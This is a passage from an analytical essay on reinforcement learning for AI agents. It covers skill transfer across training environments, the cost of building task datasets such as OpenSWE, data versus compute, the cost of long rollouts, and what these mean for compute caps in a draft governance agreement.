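| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 9.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 22.0% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 23.9% |

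Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen worse at calling tools and Gemma better, so the effect depended on the model as well as the training data. Adding 5,000 coding problems further improved Qwen's programming and planning but lowered its tool-calling score to 20.6%.

Imitation did much more damage. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on all 14. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which RL reinforces every strategy that solves the training problems, while fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies the teacher used. Copying a teacher's trajectories takes the least compute of the ways to train a good bug-fixing agent, but if this explanation also holds for agents, it is the method most likely to produce one whose skill doesn't carry over to other tasks.

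The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The fine-tuning runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs, so each update could change the model more. The tool test also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which hurts a model that has just learned to reason at length. But the programming test allowed 32,768 tokens, and both models still got much worse at it. None of the benchmarks is a long agent task.

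### Adding environments without adding compute

Mechanize's prediction concerns training on thousands of environments, so the most relevant experiments vary the number of environments and keep the amount of training the same. *RLVE* (2025) did this with automatically checked reasoning problems. It compared sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller sets, with the same training setup. All four models scored higher on 50 held-out environments when trained on more environments, which is the best evidence for the optimistic view.

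*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was trained on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 artificial ones from four kinds of environment. Training on the artificial problems led to better mathematics scores, even though there were fewer of them and both sets were about code.

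Training on a wider variety of environments did not always help agents that work from images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments, all visual puzzles and games, and set 30 aside for testing. Every training run used 7,680 problems, whatever the number of environments. As the researchers added training environments, scores fluctuated and sometimes fell. The table gives scores on the 30 held-out environments.

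| Training environments | Problems in each, on average | 4 billion parameters: one-step / multi-step tasks | 8 billion parameters: one-step / multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All 170 | 45 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| 30 drawn across categories | 256 | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 256 | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

To choose the best 30, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 break recorded attempts down into abilities, such as planning a path, and arrived at 72 core ones. A program then built up the set S by repeatedly adding the environment e with the highest value of

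$$\text{NewCoverage}(e,S)-\text{Redundancy}(e,S)-\text{Conflict}(e,S)$$

The first term counts abilities that the set does not yet cover, with more weight on core abilities. The second measures how closely e resembles an environment already in the set. Two environments conflict if training on one pushes the model's parameters in the opposite direction from training on the other. Leaving out the conflict term cut the smaller model's relative gain on the held-out environments from 40% to 3%.

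With a fixed budget, training on more environments means less practice in each, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training. But less practice can't be the whole explanation, because training on 30 randomly drawn environments gave as much practice in each as training on the chosen 30, and the results were no better overall than training on all 170.

Choosing the environments took a good deal of compute. Zhu and colleagues estimated conflicts from 100 problems per environment, with 16 attempts at each problem. The 170 candidates required 17,000 problems, more than twice as many as the training run used. The chosen set therefore saves compute only for a developer who can reuse it, as Zhu and colleagues did when they applied a selection made with the smaller model to the larger one.

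Images seem to account for much of the disagreement with *RLVE*. Zhu and colleagues made a text version of the same environments and compared a single model trained on the mixture with separate models trained on each one. Mixing lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images. Training on varied environments therefore looks more promising for agents that work through text, such as on a command line, than for small agents that read a screen.

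*Agent-World* (2026) also varied the number of environments, for agents that call software tools. The average score roughly doubled as the collection grew to 1,978 environments. Most of the improvement came by 500, and scores rose slowly after that. About half the average gain came from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Larger collections often bring more tasks and more training too, so variety may explain only part of the gain.

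*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so constant returns would also produce a smaller gain. *Agent-World* provides better evidence of a plateau, because its last step added by far the most environments. If that pattern is typical, thousands of similar environments would help little, and Mechanize's prediction would depend on finding new kinds of work for agents to practise.

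### One model for each task, or one for all

A developer who does not need transfer can get good results from a very small model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks from Kaggle competitions. In these tasks, the agent writes a program that learns from data, for example to identify plants from measurements of their leaves. The researchers report that the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, on eight of the 12. Claude ran in a good scaffold but had no further training.

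Yang and colleagues ran RL separately for each task, so their result comes from 12 specialized models rather than one generally capable model. They picked tasks for which the small model could already submit a valid answer, and they compared its best of 128 attempts with the best solution the scaffold had saved. They did not test whether a model trained on one competition did better at another.

Training took one to three days per task on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. At 40% of the chips' top speed, three days is about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, a fortieth of the level at which the draft agreement requires approval. A cap of that kind does almost nothing to stop the training of specialist agents, such as those for one competition or, like one version of SERA, for one codebase. Drafters may accept this if they are content to permit narrow tools, but those tools could include an agent that can only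 break into computer systems.

*Apodex 1.1*, by contrast, describes training one model on file, search and code environments together, first by imitation and then by RL. It argues that a model trained in realistic environments will overfit if those environments cover only a few workflows. It also reports that a 35-billion-parameter version performs about as well as some frontier systems in the company's own tests.

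Those scores are poor evidence of transfer, however. The developer groups the model's failures, including its errors on benchmarks, by the ability that is missing, and builds new training tasks to teach it. A high score may therefore mean that the training covered the kind of work in the test, not that skill carried over from other tasks. The difference hardly matters to a user, since the agent can do the work either way, but it matters a great deal to a government, because an agent that relies on coverage broadens only as fast as developers can build environments.

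### Small models and large ones

Larger models may transfer skill better, but the evidence is thin. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that noisy rewards mislead small models more easily and leave them with strategies that fail in unfamiliar environments. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on all 170 environments slightly raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar multi-step tasks but lowered the smaller model's. Tuning on LIMI's trajectories helped the larger of two GLM models more than the smaller one on other groups' benchmarks. But Xi and colleagues found almost no difference between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

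Xi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues all trained models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), another study of transfer between domains, lists testing a wider range of model sizes as future work. A decisive experiment would be to train models ranging from a few billion to several hundred billion parameters on the same environments and then test them on unrelated work. If transfer improves with size, a cap on pre-training would also reduce how much a developer gains from each environment, and a small model would need many more environments to become as versatile as a large one.

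## Whether good training data is compute in another form

A developer who needs training environments for every kind of work can have models build many of them. Those models run on the same kind of chips as a training run, so skill that an agent seems to get from good data may come partly from the compute used to make that data. If most good data were made this way, the dispute over whether data or compute matters more would partly be about whether to count that earlier compute.

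### What one set of tasks cost

OpenSWE, the set of 45,320 bug-fixing tasks, is a useful case because Fu and colleagues published what they spent on it.

| Stage | Result | Cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building environments from about 572,000 pull requests | 45,320 working tasks | $891,000 | $20 per task |
| Attempting the tasks and selecting trajectories | About 13,000 trajectories from 9,000 tasks | $576,000 | $44 per trajectory |
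| Both stages | | $1.47 million | $163 per selected task |

Fu and colleagues spent much of this money on material they threw away. The first stage cost only about $1.56 per pull request, but fewer than one in twelve pull requests became a working task. The teacher model, GLM-4.7, then attempted each task four times, and 7% of the roughly 181,000 attempts ended up in the training set.

Building containers and running tests cost much less. Fu and colleagues used 64 ordinary servers for about two weeks, or 21,500 server-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $43,000, about 5% of the first stage's cost. Most of the rest was presumably spent on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that wrote the container recipes and test scripts.

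So nearly all of the $1.47 million probably paid for computing, mostly to run language models. Computing's share would be smaller if the total included the researchers' own time. If each of the 18 authors spent 500 hours, at the $100 an hour that Greenblatt assumes for a decent software engineer, labor would add $900,000 and computing would make up 62% of the total.

The largest contribution was human work that the project didn't pay for. Every task started from a fix that somebody had already written, often with tests. If each fix took four hours, the programmers worked about 181,000 hours, worth $18 million at the same rate. Counting their work, computing falls to about 7% of the total cost. Compute could turn fixes into training tasks very cheaply, but only after people had written them.

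A similar comparison is possible in FLOP, since training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. Suppose a teacher makes k attempts for every trajectory that the developer keeps, and the student then goes over the kept data e times. The compute for generating the data, as a share of the compute for training on it, is

$$\frac{k}{3e}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{teacher}}}{N_{\text{student}}}$$

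where N is the number of parameters each model uses per token. OpenSWE had about 14 attempts per kept trajectory and five training passes. If GLM-4.7 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, as GLM-4.5 does, the share for the 32-billion-parameter student is 0.93. Making the trajectories therefore took about as much compute as training on them, even without the compute for building the environments. This assumes that attempts were equally long on average and that the software did not reprocess the history at each step.

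### Data and environments that models write

Developers also use models to write pre-training text. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the text, and the 25% excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because its developers relied unusually heavily on synthetic data. At the same proportion, generating data for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows for all post-training of an existing model.

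According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had models generate whole environments for post-training its Kimi K2 model, including the tool descriptions, tasks and grading rubrics. Developers may also train a separate reward model to do the grading, which can require generating and scoring millions of answers first. They use all this compute before or alongside the agent's own training, and whether it counts under the law varies.

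*SWE-World* replaces most of the environment with computation on AI chips. The agent still opens and edits files in a real file system, because that takes little compute and a model might invent files that don't exist. But when the agent runs a program, a trained model predicts what the program would print, including error messages. When the agent submits its patch, another model predicts the result of each test and gives a score of 0 or 1. Both predictors have access to the human-written fix, which the agent never sees.

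Training with these predictions raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified through imitation, and to 55.0% with RL. Guo and colleagues did about as well with the same model and real containers, and Ludwig and colleagues later did better, so the simulator seems to work as a substitute for execution but isn't clearly better. It saves the labor of getting old code to run, but a test that would take a little time on an ordinary processor now requires a language model. The simulator's developers also still needed real containers to record the interactions they trained it on, as well as human fixes and tests for each task.

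### How much a task is worth

A developer who pays for both compute and tasks has to decide how much to spend on each. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute per task. They argue that a buyer with a fixed budget can buy either many cheap tasks or a few good ones, and that rising compute costs favor the good ones.

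Erdil and colleagues start with the $15 per million output tokens that customers then paid for xAI's Grok 4. They treat this as the true cost of training compute, because xAI could have sold the same chip time to customers at that price. Attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they expected 500,000 a year later. At that length, with 64 attempts per task as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, using a task once would cost $480.

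They assume that a laboratory uses each task five times across its research and production runs, for a total of $2,400. With the shorter attempts of 2025, the total is $480, so they already thought it inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task.

On these figures, a laboratory that pays $100 for a task saves very little compared with what it then spends on training, and a poor task wastes much of that training. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They expected the work to move from automatic generators and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months learning a field. Erdil and colleagues sell such tasks, so the prediction also promotes their business. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported usual prices of $200 to $2,000, well above $100 but mostly below the forecast.

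The argument depends heavily on the cost of compute. Suppose a $1,100 task teaches a model twice as much as a $100 task. If each task also needs $2,400 of compute, two cheap tasks cost $5,000 in total and one expensive task costs $3,500, so the expensive task is the better buy. If each needs only $100 of compute, two cheap tasks cost $400 and the expensive one costs $1,200. In this example, the expensive task is worth its price only if compute costs more than $900 per task.

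Greenblatt's estimate of $10 to $1,000 falls mostly on the other side of that line. A commenter on his post pointed out that the two calculations use similar numbers of attempts, since 64 attempts used five times make 320 and Greenblatt assumed 100 to 1,000. They differ in the price of an attempt, which Greenblatt puts much lower, partly because he expects many attempts to need fewer reasoning tokens. His correction for retail markup would by itself reduce the $2,400 to $800.

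Greenblatt thought Mechanize might have overstated how much companies would spend on an average environment by a factor of ten or more, although he agreed with the direction. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks, and found a price of thousands of dollars more plausible for some environments than for a typical one. That seems right, because a laboratory has no reason to pay the same for a ten-minute repair as for a task that takes days.

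### Complements and substitutes

Erdil and colleagues base their conclusion on the claim that data and compute are complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. The table combines compute and task quality, each set to 1 or 4, in three ways.

| Compute | Task quality | Substitutes: the sum | Complements: the product | Strict complements: the smaller value |
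|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Suppose a developer has 1 unit of compute, and task quality is 1 for poor tasks and 4 for good ones. If the training result is the sum of compute and task quality, three more units of compute add 3 with either kind of task. If it is the product, they add 3 with poor tasks and 12 with good ones. If it is the smaller of the two values, they add nothing with poor tasks and 3 with good ones. So if data and compute are complements, as in the last two cases, better environments make additional compute more valuable, and a developer who acquires them has more reason to buy chips.

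If a developer's compute is capped at 1, better tasks quadruple the result when it is the product of compute and task quality, but don't change it when it is the smaller of the two. Showing that a compute cap would hold capability down therefore requires showing that the gains from better tasks run out at a fixed level of compute, not just that data and compute are complements.

Choosing tasks by pass rate multiplies the value of training compute for a while, since the same compute yields many more useful groups of attempts, but this gain stops growing once most groups are useful. Greenblatt similarly describes better methods of making environments as a multiplier on both training compute and the money spent on environments.

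Imitation looks more like substituting data for compute. Switching to OpenSWE helped Fu and colleagues' smaller model much more than their larger one, which made up for much of the difference in size. This is probably because the trajectories carry over the results of the teacher's training. The student's developer needs less compute because the teacher's developer has already used compute to train the teacher. In that sense, the trajectories are compute in another form, though the student's own training takes very little of it.

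### What more compute buys on the same tasks

If compute and tasks are complements, extra compute should bring less and less when the tasks stay the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this with more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. In most of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model practiced repeatedly on the same collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, apart from 1,000 that they held back for testing. They found that the share of test attempts that succeed, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increases:

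$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. On their longest run with this model, A was 0.645 and B was 1.7. With that B, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain from 50% to about 76%, but doubling it from eight to sixteen times C_mid raises the share only from 97% to 99%.

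Results from the first 50,000 chip-hours of this run closely predicted those from the next 50,000. A developer can therefore estimate early when more compute on a set of tasks will bring little further improvement with a given model and method. An RL run also uses most of its hardware to produce training data. In the standard setup, 64 of the 80 chips only generated attempts, and the other 16 updated the model.

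Several changes raised the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues tried them one at a time:

- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.
- Replacing the formula that turns scores into updates raised it by a large margin.
- Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches of problems.
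- A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The paper is inconsistent about two of them. According to its summary, the choice of problems during training and the method of running generation and updates in parallel mainly affect efficiency. But in one experiment, dropping problems once the model solved them 90% of the time raised the ceiling, and according to an appendix, the parallel method affects the ceiling too.

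Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours each. The ceilings hardly changed, and most of the remaining differences were in efficiency. A change that raises the ceiling of a poor method may therefore add little to a good one. None of these experiments compared good and bad collections of tasks, and the equation assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. So although the results show that gains from more compute level off at a ceiling, they don't show how far better tasks would raise it.

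The ceiling can matter more than a legal limit. A pass over the problems took about 1,000 updates and 1,500 chip-hours, with 768 attempts per update and at most about 14,000 tokens per attempt. That is at most 7 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate per hour, the whole run of 100,000 chip-hours used less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of the draft agreement's limit on post-training. A small model can therefore learn most of what it can from a set of problems before it reaches that limit, and its developer would then gain more from new tasks or a better method than from permission to use more compute. A larger model would also raise the ceiling, but the cap on pre-training limits that option.

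Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of better data. They compared 200 steps of RL on mathematics alone with 200 steps on mathematics and coding problems, using their Qwen model and the same number of attempts per step in both cases. Besides the S-shaped curve, they fitted a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Their coefficients give the following gains per doubling of chip-hours.

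| Benchmark | Gain per doubling, mathematics only | Gain per doubling, with coding | Fitted ceiling, mathematics only | Fitted ceiling, with coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.9 points | 2.1 points | 100% | 90% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 3.9 | 6.6 | 36% | 47% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 26% | 36% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 100% | 49% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 69% | 76% |

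On all five benchmarks, additional compute improved results more after the researchers added the coding problems, as expected if data and compute are complements. The fitted ceilings are less reliable. The two values of 100% are the maximum the fitting procedure allowed, and for LiveCodeBench the midpoint lies so far beyond the observed compute that the data barely constrain it. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both curves are approximations over a limited range, so a fitted ceiling need not be a real limit.

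Both runs then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the curve with constant gains, while the mixed run began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. With one run for each mixture, the experiment can't establish how much the coding problems help. It does suggest that better data makes compute more productive for a time, after which the developer needs better data again.

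### How far data reduces to compute

The strongest reason to regard data as compute is that models now do most of the work people once did for each new task. Models built OpenSWE's containers and test scripts. Alibaba's Qwen team made tasks by introducing bugs into working code, so it didn't need a person to write a fix for each one. As models get better at this work, a developer with more chips can make more tasks, and the advantage of good data increasingly goes to whoever has the most compute.

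This argument is convincing for software, where programmers have written an enormous amount of code and tests and a machine can check the result, but much less so elsewhere. Somebody has to decide what counts as good work, and more compute does not settle that. Even in OpenSWE, the automatic checks let through a task whose tests didn't match the written request. A model also can't generate facts it has never had access to, such as how a particular hospital schedules its operations or why a company rejected a design. It can invent plausible versions, but an agent that practices on them may learn the wrong routine. For such work, experts or the owners of the records supply information that more compute can't replace.

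Unlike an hour of chip time, a dataset can also be reused by any number of developers. Fu and colleagues published all their environments. If ten developers train on them, the $1.47 million cost comes to $147,000 each, and an eleventh developer adds almost nothing to the total. The data does lose value over time, because a model stops learning from tasks it nearly always passes. Greenblatt also expects advances in making training data to carry over less well than other advances to models several years later.

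So a limit on compute can fail to restrict data, even data that took a great deal of compute to make. If a government had imposed a strict cap before Fu and colleagues started, they might never have had the models they needed to build OpenSWE. If it imposed one now, all 45,320 tasks would still be available, and a developer could train on them without repeating the computation that produced them.

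## How longer tasks raise the cost of training

Developers can download OpenSWE's 45,320 tasks instead of building them, but reinforcement learning on those tasks still uses compute for every attempt, and longer attempts use more. Fixing a bug is a much shorter task than running a software project for weeks, so a limit on training compute that hardly affects bug-fixing agents might still hold back agents trained on longer tasks.

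### The cost of one task

For each token of a rollout, RL takes about 2 operations per active parameter to generate it and 6 to learn from it, so using a task once takes about

$$C = 8 \times N \times T \times G$$

operations, where N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens in a rollout, including the tool output that the model reads, and G the number of rollouts. With 32 billion active parameters, 500,000 tokens and 64 rollouts, that is

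8 × (32 × 10^9) × 500,000 × 64 ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The table shows how many times a developer could use a task, with 64 rollouts each time, under the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Tokens per rollout | FLOP per task, 32 billion active | Tasks within 10^23 FLOP | FLOP per task, 3 billion active | Tasks within 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 305,000 | 3.1 × 10^16 | 3.3 million |
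| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 61,000 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 650,000 |
| 500,000 | 8.2 × 10^18 | 12,000 | 7.7 × 10^17 | 130,000 |
| 5 million | 8.2 × 10^19 | 1,200 | 7.7 × 10^18 | 13,000 |

With the larger model, one pass over a set the size of OpenSWE would take 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 20,000 tokens per rollout. At 500,000 tokens, it would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the limit.

These figures are too low for long rollouts because they leave out attention. For each new token, attention adds about 4 × layers × attention width operations per earlier token. In a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and an attention width of 8,192, attention takes as much compute per token as the parameters do once the context reaches about 30,000 tokens. Keeping a whole 500,000-token rollout in that model's context would bring the total to about nine times the figure in the table. Developers avoid much of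 this by shortening the context during the job or by using kinds of attention that need less compute, as Alibaba's Qwen team did in part of Qwen3-Coder-Next.

### How fast rollouts have lengthened

Erdil and colleagues estimate that each task takes $2,400 in compute, assuming 500,000 tokens. They put an average attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task at about 20,000 tokens. Their growth rate for transcript length comes from Epoch AI, which had observed a roughly fivefold increase each year. At that rate, frontier rollouts would grow from 100,000 tokens in August 2025 to 5 million in early 2028.

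Projects that published details in 2026 mostly describe shorter rollouts. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, describes contexts that often reach tens of thousands of tokens. *QwenGyre* (2026) presents a system for longer jobs, with hundreds of interactions per attempt, each depending on the ones before. RL can also lengthen rollouts by itself. The average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 while the Qwen team trained its software-engineering model. Rollouts are clearly getting longer, but none of this confirms that they grow fivefold every year.

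Over time, models need fewer tokens to do the same work. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. A fixed budget may therefore cover more tasks of any given difficulty each year. Rollouts lengthen because developers move on to harder tasks.

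### Time and sandboxes

More chips let a developer run more rollouts at once, but they do much less to speed up a single rollout, because each step depends on the last. At 50 tokens per second, writing 500,000 tokens takes nearly three hours and writing 5 million takes 28 hours, even if the tools respond instantly. A training run of 1,000 updates, each waiting for new rollouts, would take about four months with the shorter rollouts and more than three years with the longer ones.

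GRPO makes the waiting worse because it can't calculate any advantage until every attempt in the group has a score. *QwenGyre* points out that one slow attempt can therefore delay training on the whole group. Long requests also strain memory. According to *WAR*, the stored intermediate results for one long request can grow to tens of gigabytes, which forces the system to run fewer requests at once or to discard results and recompute them. Adding machines doesn't solve this if the system distributes requests badly among them.

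Developers can save time by training on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model while new rollouts are still running. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reports that training on rollouts at most two versions old worked about as well as waiting for new ones. But RL on language models often becomes unstable when the rollouts are too old, according to the blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026).

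Every rollout also needs its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, for as long as it runs. A batch of 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each needs 2,048 sandboxes, possibly for hours. If the servers running the model can't keep up, the agent's software may time out, and the attempt may fail regardless of the agent's decisions. The failing grade then trains the model to avoid behaviour that may have been good.

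Hardware and software are getting better at running agents. In its *Data Insights* series, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The difference helps a developer who is short of chips or time, but not one who has reached a FLOP limit, because a faster rollout takes just as many operations.

### How much a long attempt teaches

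Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn far less per token from RL than from pre-training. Longer rollouts would justify their extra compute if a model learned more from them.

He measures the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. In pre-training, the model finds out after every token what the text really contained. This reveals at most about 16 bits per token, and about 3 for most of the training, because the model can already guess much of what comes next. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, it gets a single verdict on the whole rollout. If the pass rate is p, that verdict carries

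$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and only 0.14 bits at 2%. A group of 64 rollouts with 500,000 tokens each therefore provides at most 64 bits, whereas the same 32 million tokens of pre-training text would provide about 96 million.

Ord thinks this explains why RL makes models very skilled in the areas where developers apply it but adds little skill elsewhere. That fits the experiment by Xi and colleagues, in which practice in one environment helped little in the others. Ord also warns that these numbers are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are much more useful than others.

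A grader can provide more information by giving partial scores. The coding environments in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) have about 206 tests each, so the number of tests passed can take about 207 values and carries at most about 7.7 bits, which is tiny compared with a gap of a million. Partial scores also let GRPO learn from a group in which no attempt passes every test but some pass more than others.

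Developers can also judge individual steps. Qwen checked the format of every tool call during RL and penalised the tokens of invalid calls, so the penalty applied to the step that had gone wrong. With an average of 130 turns per rollout, this could add more than a hundred checks to each one. But these checks cover only format, and there is no simple rule for judging whether step 40 of a long project was a good idea.

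*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives the best reply to Ord. RL supplies few bits, but they concern whether the model did the task, while most of the information in pre-training concerns the exact wording of texts. The essay points out that RL can bring large gains in as few as ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successes supplies information at every token, yet it works less well than RL. The essay still accepts that RL can move a model only a short distance, so the base model must already succeed sometimes. Developers therefore often add a stage of training on agent-like data before RL, as the Qwen team did. For long tasks, much of the cost may lie in getting a model to its first successes.

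### Whether more RL compute is worth buying

In a second essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute for answering raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a roughly similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

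Scaling up RL still took little extra compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. If a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute grows by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

Epoch AI replied that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better RL methods can more than double the slope. It thinks developers have probably made RL more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks. That would make the 10,000-fold figure out of date.

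A commenter on Ord's second essay also noticed that rollouts that grow longer during training can explain the shallow slope, whereas a constant disadvantage in information per token would, by itself, shift the whole curve without flattening it. If rollout length increases in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows roughly this pattern, with answers growing from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 updates. The commenter therefore suggested that developers could improve returns by controlling rollout length.

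If Ord's figures are right, a developer held to a tenth of the RL compute could make up the loss by letting the agent use about three times as many tokens on each task. Those tokens would not count toward a cap on training. But this works only for tasks the agent can already do with more time. Epoch AI notes that RL also lets models do tasks they previously could not do in any amount of time, including many of METR's.

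### Ways to cut the cost

The most reliable way to reduce training compute is to use a model with fewer active parameters, because compute falls in proportion. Going from 32 billion to 3 billion cuts it almost elevenfold. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 3 billion active parameters, scored 42.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, when Qwen tested it with SWE-agent. GLM-4.7, which has 32 billion, scored 45.1%. The smaller model did worse on command-line work, where its best score was 36.2%, compared with 58.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

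Another way is to train a model to imitate long, successful attempts instead of using RL. *From Repositories to Training Environments* presents RepoFactory, which turns existing Python projects into tasks that require an agent to write the whole project from a description. The median project has 4,200 lines of code. A teacher model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted each of 10,159 tasks five times, and the developers kept 10,947 good trajectories. Training on them raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. That is slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1% but far below Claude Opus 5's 75.3%.

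If every trajectory filled the model's window of 262,144 tokens, three training passes would take about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/600 of the limit on post-training. The teacher has 95 billion active parameters, so generating its attempts at that length would have taken about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 16 times as much. The saving in compute again depends on having a strong teacher.

Developers may not need to train on whole trajectories. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained agents on only the first part of a teacher's work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, an agent trained on the first 12,000 tokens solved 29 tasks, compared with 26 for one trained on 16,000, and its training took 30% less time. Agents trained on very short beginnings stopped too early, while those trained on long ones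 kept going when they should have stopped. Dang and colleagues got better results by training on short beginnings first, then adding only the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability. With half of the long data, the number of successful attempts rose from 110 to 122 and training took 23% less time. These trajectories are short by frontier standards, so the best cut-off for a 500,000-token job could be very different.

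When a model fails every attempt at a task, a developer can have a stronger model help with just part of it. *When Every Rollout Fails* describes a method called SPLICE, in which the stronger model proposes short segments and the model being trained continues from them, which shows whether the segments helped. SPLICE showed no early advantage, but it ended with a higher success rate than imitation or ReLIFT, another method that uses outside guidance. It also took less time than either and made less use of the stronger, more expensive model.

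Rollouts can also share their beginnings. If 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each branch halfway through, the model generates about 16 million tokens instead of 32 million. *QwenGyre* describes a system that branches executions at tool calls and selects trajectories from them for training. But comparing the rollouts' scores can't show whether the early decisions were good, because all the rollouts share them.

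Context compression replaces old material in the agent's context with a summary. This reduces memory use and attention compute, but each token still takes 8 operations per parameter, so compression would help most where attention takes most of the compute. If it cut the average context of the model in the earlier example from 250,000 tokens to 50,000, the compute per token would fall by a factor of about 3.5. RepoFactory compressed the context during testing once it was 80% full, but did not measure how much compute this would save in training.

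Developers can save on choosing tasks as well. Measuring pass rates takes many full rollouts, so it gets more expensive as tasks get longer. RepoFactory instead scores each task with a formula based on its code:

$$Q=A\cdot C\cdot S$$

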